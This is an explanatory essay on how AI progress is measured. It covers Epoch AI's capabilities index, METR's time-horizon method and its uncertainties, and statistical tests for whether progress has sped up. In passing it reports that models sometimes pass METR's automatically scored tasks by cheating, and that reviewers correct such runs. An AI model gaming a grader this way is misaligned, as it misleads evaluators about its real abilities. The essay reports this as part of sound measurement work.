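A monotone rescaling changes the distances between scores but keeps their order. In the invented series below, the frontier gains 14 ECI points every year. The third column converts each score into a task length that doubles every 5 points. According to Epoch AI, this was roughly the relationship between the ECI and METR's time horizon when the index launched. The last column uses the formula 10 · √((ECI − 110) / 14).

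| Year | ECI | Task length | Square-root scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 1 minute | 0 |
| 1 | 124 | 7 minutes | 10 |
| 2 | 138 | 49 minutes | 14.1 |
| 3 | 152 | 5.6 hours | 17.3 |
| 4 | 166 | 39 hours | 20 |

The models and their order are the same in every column, but progress looks steady in the second, explosive in the third and slowing in the fourth. Lewis similarly regards the two most popular charts of AI progress, the gently rising ECI and the steeply curving time horizon, as essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis.

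A speed-up can disappear in the same way. Suppose the frontier scores 110, 117, 124, 138 and 152 in successive years, so the yearly gain doubles from 7 points to 14. If each point above 124 represented only half as much ability as a point below it, the true gains would all be equal and there would be no speed-up. The scale would have to change at exactly the score where the yearly gain doubled. That would normally be an unlikely coincidence, but it is less unlikely if new kinds of test and new kinds of model arrived together.

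### Replies, and what survives

One argument for the ECI is that it agrees with other measures. Ho and colleagues used their ability scores to predict the logarithm of METR's time horizons, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect prediction). Predictions from single benchmarks with enough data had a median R² of 0.62. Combining benchmarks therefore seems to capture something that METR also measures, using different tasks and a different method.

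This is good evidence that the two measures share an underlying trait, but weaker evidence that either has equal units. Epoch AI found a faster recent trend in the ECI, in METR's time horizons and in a mathematics index, but not in WeirdML. Lewis replies that METR's task collection also combines short, simple tasks with longer and probably steeper ones, and that models moved from the first group to the second in about 2024. The same distortion could then affect both measures. It would not affect WeirdML, because WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope. Epoch AI instead attributes the exception to WeirdML's limit of five attempts and its ban on outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. Both explanations fit the results, and a single exception is not enough to show which is right.

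The ECI can be defended more convincingly as a forecasting tool. Epoch AI judges its trend lines by fitting them to earlier data and checking their forecasts against later scores. If a simple trend on the ECI scale forecasts future scores well, a planner can use it whether or not each point represents the same amount of "true" capability. Lewis's argument doesn't apply to this use. However, successful forecasts of the ECI do not show that anything else rises steadily with it.

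Others prefer to measure capability in hours of human work, a unit everyone understands. Lewis accepts that the hours are real but doubts that capability is proportional to them. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the advance from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

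Lewis's objection most weakens comparisons between distant parts of the scale. Ho and colleagues estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was nearly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the later step less impressive. They suggested that GPT-5 had seemed a smaller step because many models were released in between, or that they had too little data on early models. Lewis suspects that the method itself produces these distances, in which case there is no contradiction to explain. Evidence from benchmarks alone probably could not prove him wrong.

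Comparisons in time depend much less on the choice of scale than comparisons in points. If a cheap model reaches a score in November that the frontier reached in May, it is six months behind on any scale that keeps scores in the same order. If one company takes six months to get from 140 to 150 and another takes twelve, the first crossed that range twice as fast, regardless of how much capability a point represents. These comparisons still depend on which benchmarks go into the index and on the error in each score.

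The company with the contract-checking tool can also avoid the question of true capability by treating its own contracts as one more benchmark. Suppose its best model handles 60% of them correctly and an older model, 7 ECI points lower, handled 45%. On a logistic curve, reaching 90% takes another 21 ECI points, or about 18 months at 14 points a year. On a straight line, it takes 14 points, or 12 months. The shape of the curve, discussed in the third premise, therefore changes the company's forecast by six months. Tests over the next six months probably won't show which curve is right, because by then the logistic curve gives 73% and the straight line 75%, too close to tell apart with most sets of contracts. After a year, they give 83% and 90%.

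## Measuring capability by the length of tasks a model can finish

METR's time horizon measures a model's capability in hours of human work instead of points. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* explains that METR chose task length because models often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

The tasks come from HCAST and RE-Bench, two collections of research and software-engineering problems, and from a set of short software tasks. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) describes some of them in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The easiest, such as answering a factual question about a programming language, take a few seconds. One eight-hour task is to write code for graphics chips that speeds up a Python program for testing trading strategies. One of the longest, repairing the control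 software of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip, takes about 30 hours.

METR turns these tasks into a horizon in five steps.

1. METR hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. About four people typically attempt each task.
2. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one hour and four hours give two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.
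3. It connects the model to software that lets it use tools, tunes this set-up on a small group of practice tasks, and then launches six independent runs on each test task.
4. A program marks each run as a success or a failure. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got the mark by cheating and correct the results.
5. METR fits a logistic curve to the results and finds the human times at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

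If p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

Here α stands for the model's ability and β for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic function behind the ECI, except that human time takes the place of a difficulty calculated from other models' scores. At 50% the left side is zero, and at 80% it is ln 4, or 1.386, so the two horizons are

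h₅₀ = 2^(α/β) and h₈₀ = 2^((α − 1.386)/β)

When GPT-5 came out, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) recorded METR's original figures for it as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio of 137 minutes to 25 is 5.48, or 2.45 doublings. The two parameters that determine the whole curve are then β = 1.386 / 2.45 = 0.565 and α = 0.565 × log₂ 137 = 4.01.

| Time a person needs | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
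|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 16 hours | 17% |

The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. On this curve, GPT-5 should fail one in sixteen five-minute tasks and complete a quarter of eight-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon would be only about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

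Many teams need more than 50% reliability, so they have to wait until some time after the 50% horizon reaches the length of their tasks. If the curve keeps the same steepness, the 80% horizon stays 2.45 doublings behind the 50% horizon. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, frontier models would reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length about nine months after they reached 50%.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports the same pattern across METR's data. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, every run had the same result,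 compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. If a model fails a task once, trying again will therefore help less often than the average success rate suggests.

### Human time is not running time

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can finish, based on how long they take people. It is often mistaken for the length of time a model can work unattended, but the model's own working time does not count toward it. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon might need only half an hour for a task that takes a person two hours.

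Many short tasks do not add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. Checking 500 contracts might take a lawyer weeks, but a model's success at it would not be evidence that the model could handle a single project lasting weeks. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem and the next step depends on what the programmer has already tried.

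Task lengths are based on how long the work takes a person who is new to it. METR suggests thinking of a new employee or a freelancer with little background knowledge. An engineer who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task in much less time.

### How the doubling time changed

METR's March 2025 estimate of seven months per doubling came from a suite of 170 tasks. In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because of confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

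| Models included | Doubling time with the old suite (95% interval) | Doubling time with the January 2026 suite (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 195.8 days (162 to 223) | 196.5 days |
| From 2023 | 165.3 days (129 to 211) | 130.8 days (107 to 161) |
| From 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

The estimated long-run rate hardly changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023 instead of re-testing them. The estimated rate since 2023 rose noticeably, although the models had not changed. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

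The estimated doubling time between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5 depends on the task suite. With the old suite, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes to 138, which is 4.7 doublings in 877 days, or one every 188 days. With the new suite, it rose from 3.5 minutes to 214, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 148 days. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things.

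Changing the software that runs the tests made less difference overall, but it could still shift individual results. When METR reran the old tasks on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing system, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. Both changes were well within the margins of error.

### The 16-hour ceiling

METR can estimate a model's horizon only if the suite contains some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. By early 2026, the suite was running out of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated".

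A time horizon is very uncertain when a model saturates the task set, because there are too few failures to rule out very high values. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is more than a year of progress at the recent rate. METR had earlier estimated about 14.5 hours for the same model, and METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed that estimate to eight hours or 20.

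In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The chart therefore showed that the model could do long tasks, but it was of little use for estimating the model's lead over Opus 4.6, because the two models' intervals overlap almost completely.

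Adding longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and the usual four attempts would cost at least $32,000. Experienced programmers with jobs also may not have a month to spare. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite.

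METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five hard tasks over ten business days before the model's release in September. One task was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, which it could no longer determine by measuring a time horizon on the old task suite.

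### Longer tasks in November 2026

METR published a new version of the chart on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. It also has more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgment and that the models still fail.

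The update covers recent public models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that frontier models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

That is about 110 days, which falls between the January suite's doubling times of 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. The new result supports the fast recent trend but is weak evidence of any further speed-up. A rough check gives a similar rate. The horizon rose from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September, which is 1.7 doublings in about seven months, or one every four months. The same calculation gives a doubling every 2.4 months if Opus 4.6 is placed at the bottom of its interval, and a fall in the horizon if it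 is placed at the top. The two models were also measured on different suites, so a trend fitted to many models is a much better guide than this pair.

The new suite lets METR test models on longer tasks, but most of its human times are estimates, so METR now relies more on people's guesses about how long the work would take.

### How much the human times matter

An error that multiplies every task's human time by the same factor changes the horizons but not the doubling time. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too.

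An error that grows with task length changes the estimated doubling time. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and 35 months later Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. That is 7.5 doublings, or one every 4.7 months. If METR estimated the length of short tasks correctly but overestimated the length of long ones by a factor of two, Opus 4.6 would have a horizon of about six hours, and the doubling time would be 5.4 months.

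*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, including the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. No variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported horizon of ten hours could therefore be anywhere from about four to 23 hours.

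METR's averaging also leaves out people who failed. If only the quickest experts finish a hard task, their average time is shorter than most experts would need. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR suspects an error in the other direction, because the people it times lack the background knowledge of someone who does similar work every day, so they probably take longer. These biases may partly cancel out, but nobody has shown that they do.

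ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, because METR has not released enough data about who attempted which tasks. If it had assigned people this way, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks. Recent models would then have longer horizons than METR reports, and the true doubling time would be shorter.

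There is good evidence that human time tracks difficulty for AI on these tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and compared it with the logarithm of human time. The R² was 0.81, and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. *BRIDGE* then used this relationship to estimate human times for tasks that lacked exact timings, including those in SWE-bench Verified. METR could estimate missing human times for its longest tasks in the same way, at a fraction of the cost of hiring people. But these estimates would depend on the models' results, so they could not serve as an independent measure for evaluating the models.

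### Tenfold steps of different sizes

Lewis doubts that equal steps on any chart of AI capability represent equal gains. Nguyen and Fithian found a clear case of unequal steps in METR's own data, covering 228 tasks and 26 models. They kept METR's basic method but dropped the assumption that difficulty rises by the same amount with every doubling of human time. Their equation is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

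The function f converts the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for AI. It can be curved, but it never decreases as human time increases, and it is the same for every model. METR's version is the special case in which f is a straight line.

The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is only slightly harder for the models than one that takes 3 minutes. A model therefore needs much less added ability to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

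Nguyen and Fithian tested the curve on groups of tasks they had left out of the fit. Both of their statistical models beat the straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from language models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 period, and some of those models' new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest language models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

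The correction therefore matters more for the history of AI progress than for the latest 50% horizons. It may matter more for 80% horizons than for 50% horizons, because 80% horizons are much shorter. GPT-5's original 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls within the flat region, where success rates barely change with task length, so a small error in the curve could move the horizon by many minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. They were closer to METR's estimates than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons were. METR's chart may therefore represent the growth in the models' ability well, even if some of the times on its axis are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. METR does not use release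 dates to estimate the horizons, so its method does not force the points onto a straight line.

Their warning about longer tasks applies to the November suite. The relationship between human time and difficulty is roughly linear for tasks of up to about a day, but it could flatten or steepen beyond that. If week-long tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than day-long ones, a model that could finish day-long tasks would need only a small improvement to finish week-long ones. A straight-line fit would not reveal this, so METR would need to estimate f again with the new tasks.

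### Are the tasks like real work?

Critics most often object to the choice of tasks. METR needs work that a computer can mark, and Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this favours clear-cut problems over the messier ones in real jobs. Lee points out that real tasks are often tied to other tasks and require dealing with other people. The goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the work was good. He expects these complications to matter more as tasks stretch to weeks or months. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to how people use the chart, which they often share to suggest that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

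METR accepts much of this. Its original study found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and a follow-up found that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. A colleague might still send back a program that passes every test. METR has also begun to add open-ended tasks, which the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor called a welcome change, according to Newsroom America.

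The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. A self-contained two-hour programming task is fairly normal work, but very few people spend three years on a project without talking to anyone. It isn't clear whether a model with a three-year horizon should be able to replace an employee for three years, or only do the parts of the job that someone could write down in advance. METR's older suite had no tasks that involved a conversation with a person, so its results could not settle the question.

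METR's main defence is that the trend seems to extend beyond software. When it studied other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If so, the growth rate carries over to other kinds of work better than the number of hours does. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of maths and programming problems. It similarly treats the horizon as a summary of one benchmark that varies with the choice of people and tasks, not as a fixed property of the model.

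The method may not work at all in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of video understanding in which the time humans needed for a task had little to do with whether models succeeded at it. They also cite later research by Mertens and colleagues that found the same weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon means little in these cases because there is no clear task length at which the success rate crosses 50%.

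The company with the contract-checking tool can find out which case it is in by timing its lawyers on a few dozen contracts, running the model several times on each, and plotting success against the lawyers' time. If success falls steadily as contracts take longer, the company can use the 80% point to identify the contracts the model already handles fairly reliably. If the model fails on ten-minute contracts as often as on two-hour ones, the company would do better to track the percentage of contracts the model gets right and look for whatever else makes a contract hard.

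## Fitting a trend and testing whether progress has sped up

Analysts usually estimate the rate of progress by fitting a straight line with least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. The method gives one slope for any set of scores, even if the real rate doubled halfway through. To find out whether progress has sped up, analysts have to fit other shapes as well and decide which one to believe.

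### Three shapes that fit the same scores

A jump raises the frontier once, a change of slope replaces one steady rate of progress with another, and continuous acceleration means the rate keeps rising. All three patterns may fit a data set of a dozen scores.

Suppose the best model's score, recorded every quarter for three years, is 100, 102, 103, 105, 106, 108, 113, 115, 117, 119, 122, 125. The table shows the least-squares fit for each shape. The typical error is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the fitted and recorded scores.

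| Shape | Points per year | Typical error | Forecast after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 2.8 points after the sixth score | 7.8 throughout | 0.8 | 127 | 131 | 139 |
| Change of slope after the sixth score | 7.6, then 10.9 | 0.8 | 130 | 136 | 147 |
| Continuous acceleration (a quadratic curve) | 6.2 at the start, 12.3 at the end | 0.7 | 132 | 139 | 154 |

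All three fit better than a single straight line, which has a typical error of 1.0, and they fit almost equally well. Their fits differ by less than a tenth of a point, while Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single frontier model can be six points wide. But the three forecasts are about four points apart after six months and 15 points apart after two years.

### Why a close fit to old data is weak evidence

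In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) showed how much the conclusion depends on the choice of curve. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Its typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

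The comparison is biased towards the S-curve. Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. A ten-minute error is small for GPT-5 and very large for GPT-4, but measuring in minutes counts both the same. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable, and that they judged the S-curve on the data they had used to fit it.

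Later models' horizons rule out this particular S-curve, which levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR's horizons at that time were 91 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 110 minutes for Grok 4 in July, which implies a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 in September. METR's new task suites account for only part of the gap between these horizons and the ceiling.

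Ge and colleagues also make a broader argument that is harder to dismiss. They treat capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying model and one for reasoning. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves keeps growing until the last one flattens, so a series of separate breakthroughs can look like one smooth exponential. Their fit puts the inflection point for underlying models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. METR's November results show no levelling off yet, but if this account is right, continued growth depends on new breakthroughs, which a smooth past trend doesn't guarantee.

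### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

A more flexible curve can always follow old data more closely, so a better test is how well it predicts data it has not seen. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026, Epoch AI applied this test to four measures:

- the ECI, with GPT-3.5 added to take the series back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index built from several tests, including FrontierMath and a mock version of an American school competition
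- an index built from WeirdML V2, the set of unusual machine-learning problems.

It fitted eight curves to each measure. In the equations, y is the score and t is the number of years since the first observation.

| Curve | Equation | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, a new slope or both |
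| Piecewise line | A straight line with at most one break | A change of slope at a date the data choose |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | A rate that creeps upward |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A rate that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A rate that keeps rising, quickly or slowly depending on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | A rate that grows by a constant percentage |
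| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at a finite date |

For METR's measure, the straight line already represents exponential growth because the scores are logarithms. The exponential curve would mean that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

The test simulates updating a forecast as new models arrive. For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and predicted everything after that. It then added one observation, fitted the curves again and predicted the remainder, repeating this to the end of the series. For the other measures, the first cutoff fell between January 2024 and January 2025, late enough to give each curve at least four or five points. Epoch AI scored the predictions at several distances, from the next point to a year ahead. It had chosen six months as the main distance in advance, which prevented it from picking whichever distance gave the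 most striking result.

Progress on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index had sped up compared with a single line from 2023 onwards. The reasoning split predicted best across the three. Epoch AI then checked whether removing one observation, or a block of a tenth of the daily data, would change which fit predicted best. It declined to give a precise growth rate because several other upward-bending curves came close on individual measures.

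A single line fit worse than other curves on three measures, which is strong evidence of a speed-up. The evidence for the reasoning split is weaker, because Epoch AI chose its eight curves in 2026, when it was already clear that reasoning models had mattered. A forecaster in June 2024 wouldn't have thought to include that curve and would have had no reasoning models to fit it to. Epoch AI also notes that the division isn't clean. Over the same few months, developers expanded reinforcement learning and gave models more computing power for each answer.

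On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted scores best. The benchmark's constraints on models may explain this, but Epoch AI also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. A change of slope is hard to detect when the period before it is so short, so the result doesn't show that progress on these problems stayed steady.

### Mostly mathematics and programming

The three measures that sped up overlap in subject, so they are not independent samples of what AI can do. One index covers only mathematics, METR's tasks are mainly software work, and Ho and colleagues think the benchmarks behind their version of the general index probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

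The fields with the best data, mathematics and programming, are also the ones where the new training methods should help most, partly because a computer can check proofs, numerical answers and programs that have to pass tests. This makes the tasks easy to turn into benchmarks that researchers can run on years of models. It also makes them suitable for reinforcement learning, which needs a reliable signal of success for each attempt. Epoch AI adds that laboratories have explicitly aimed to improve in both fields.

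Epoch AI says that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check, such as negotiating a contract. Scores can differ even between the two favoured fields, mathematics and software. According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the ECI and 164 on the software version, a gap equal to about five months of progress at 14 points a year. A company that sells contract tools should treat the general speed-up as a reason to test whether progress has also sped up on its own documents.

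### Two descriptions of the same index

Epoch AI initially found that the ECI's growth sped up from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. It later described the speed-up by model type, giving 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models.

| | One line with a break | Two separate lines |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2021 to December 2025 | March 2023 to June 2026 |
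| Models fitted | 17 overall records | 10 non-reasoning and 13 reasoning records |
| Slower rate | 8.3 points a year | 6.4 points a year |
| Faster rate | 15.5 points a year | 14.2 points a year |
| Date of the change | 8 April 2024, chosen by the fit | September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out |
| Jump | None possible | 4.7 points |

For the single broken line, Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates for the break and kept the one with the smallest squared errors. It then compared the result with an unbroken line using AIC and BIC, two scores that improve with a closer fit and worsen with extra parameters. The broken line scored better on both, with odds in its favour of about 13 to 1 on AIC and 6 to 1 on BIC. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the broken line scored better 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC.

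The date of the speed-up is much less certain than the speed-up itself. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and its 90% interval for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one runs from 1.3 to 3.1. Strangely, the whole date interval falls before OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

The shape of the fitted line probably explains much of this. Its two halves have to meet, so it can't represent a jump. If a jump occurred in September 2024, the steeper half has to start earlier to reach the higher scores. The two separate lines, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model, so a connected line would naturally break somewhere in those months.

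One model's date may also have contributed. The earlier data have a single entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3. The later table splits it into a May version, which scored 127.2, and a September version, which scored 132.7. So the earlier analysis seems to have dated the September version's score to May, which would shift the break towards the spring.

The slower rates differ mainly because they describe different models. The 8.3 figure starts with Gopher and other models from late 2021, whose scores are very rough (Gopher's interval runs from 82 to 110). Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023. The 6.4 figure starts with GPT-4 and continues to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Half of its ten models came out after o1-mini had set the overall record. One of these five, Gemini 1.5 Pro, still counts as a record in the earlier analysis because of its May date.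 The other four never held the overall record, so they can't affect the broken line.

Later scores support the faster rate in both descriptions but don't show whether 14.2 or 15.5 points a year is more accurate. From GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the frontier rose at about 15 points a year. In late October the record stood at 169, and the later trend line had predicted 167. The slower line has no new data because Epoch AI classes every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. The best evidence on the shape of the trend is still the April test, in which separate lines predicted better than a line with a break. A planner in December 2026 needs only the faster rate, which is nearly the same in both descriptions.

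### How the choice of models moves the slope

The table below refits Epoch AI's scores with different selections of models.

| Series | Records in the fit | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning | GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI chose them | 6.4 |
| Non-reasoning | The same, plus GPT-3.5 from March 2022 | 5.9 |
| Non-reasoning | The same, without GPT-4 | 10.8 |
| Reasoning | o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, as Epoch AI chose them | 14.2 |
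| Reasoning | The same, without o1-mini | 13.9 |
| Reasoning | Records if OpenAI's Pro versions don't count | 13.2 |
| Reasoning | Only o1-mini to GPT-5 | 14.0 |
| Reasoning | Only GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | 16.7 |

Removing GPT-4 changes the estimates most. GPT-4 led the index for almost a year, while the next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted 104 days. It is isolated at the start of its series and well above the line through the other models in it, so including it lowers the slope. Without GPT-4, the reasoning models' rate falls from 2.2 times that of the other models to 1.3 times. The jump in September 2024 hardly changes, going from 4.7 points to 4.9.

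Deleting GPT-4 isn't justified, because it was that far ahead. Adding GPT-3.5 also brings the slope back to about 6 points a year, so the low figure is a fair average over three years. But progress was very uneven, with gains of about 8 points in the year to GPT-4, almost nothing in the next year and 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. Non-reasoning models were improving quickly by 2024, so the evidence for a jump looks stronger than the evidence that reasoning doubled the slope.

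The reasoning series is steadier, but its rate still depends on which models count as records. Excluding OpenAI's Pro versions lowers the rate by a point, because its ordinary versions then set some of the records at lower scores. The evidence for a further speed-up since GPT-5 depends on how the rate is measured. Splitting the series at GPT-5 and fitting a line to each part gives rates of 14.0 and then 16.7, but measuring from the first record to the last in each part gives 14.8 and 14.9. Ten months of records are too few to tell whether progress has sped up since GPT-5.

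METR's doubling time depends on the start date in the same way. *metr time horizons now 10x year* points out that METR's original suggestion of a faster trend in 2024 was based on only six data points. The suggestion turned out to be right, but six points were too few to distinguish a faster trend from a few good releases.

### A forecast from September 2024

Ho and colleagues backtested their index by making a forecast from old data and checking it against what happened next. They extended the frontier's straight-line trend from the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, and found that it would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose this date because it was about the worst possible for a straight-line forecast. When they included the sparse data from before 2023, the forecast fell further short.

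The size of such a miss depends heavily on the starting model. On Epoch AI's more recent scores, a line through the five record scores from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises by 2.3 points a year. Extended to August 2025, it gives 131, but GPT-5 scored 150 that month. Starting with Meta's LLaMA-65B, which came out 18 days before GPT-4 and scored 109.7, raises the slope to 9.3 points a year and the forecast to 140. LLaMA-65B led only because the table leaves out stronger models from 2022, so Epoch AI reasonably starts its trend with GPT-4. A forecaster in 2024 could still have defended either starting model, but both forecasts would have been at least nine points too low.

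### False alarms

Detecting a speed-up soon after it begins is harder than describing one years later. To measure the difficulty, Ho and colleagues simulated hundreds of models and 30 benchmarks, doubled the rate of progress at a chosen date, and looked for a break in the resulting scores. With moderate noise, their method found the change within two to three months. Noise mattered most, and raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long.

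They then ran the method on data with no speed-up. It still detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the period. If progress sped up in 20 out of 100 periods and the method caught every case, it would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80, so only about two in five alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

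On real data, their method found a break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just short of the factor of two they required to call it an acceleration. Converted roughly to the ECI scale, their rates are 8 points a year before the break and 16 after, very close to Epoch AI's. Both analyses use largely the same benchmark scores, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be with independent data.

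### When one new model looks like a speed-up

This problem came up with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic fitted two lines to its own version of the index and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 depending on which earlier model marked the break, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the results in Anthropic's report on the model. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos, which made its score less certain. Every ratio was above 1, but the ratios varied too much to give a good estimate of how much progress has sped up.

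Todd reports that Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, while outside analysts put it at about 161 on Epoch AI's scale. Epoch AI's trend line was at 159.6 in early April, so by that estimate Mythos was only about five weeks ahead of trend. A reader pointed out to Todd that both figures come from the same Anthropic data. The outside analysts had converted the score to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google as well. Anthropic's earlier models had lagged behind the frontier, so a large step for Anthropic could be a normal step for the field. Todd thought that such catching up, or an unusually large training run, was a more plausible explanation than a lasting acceleration.

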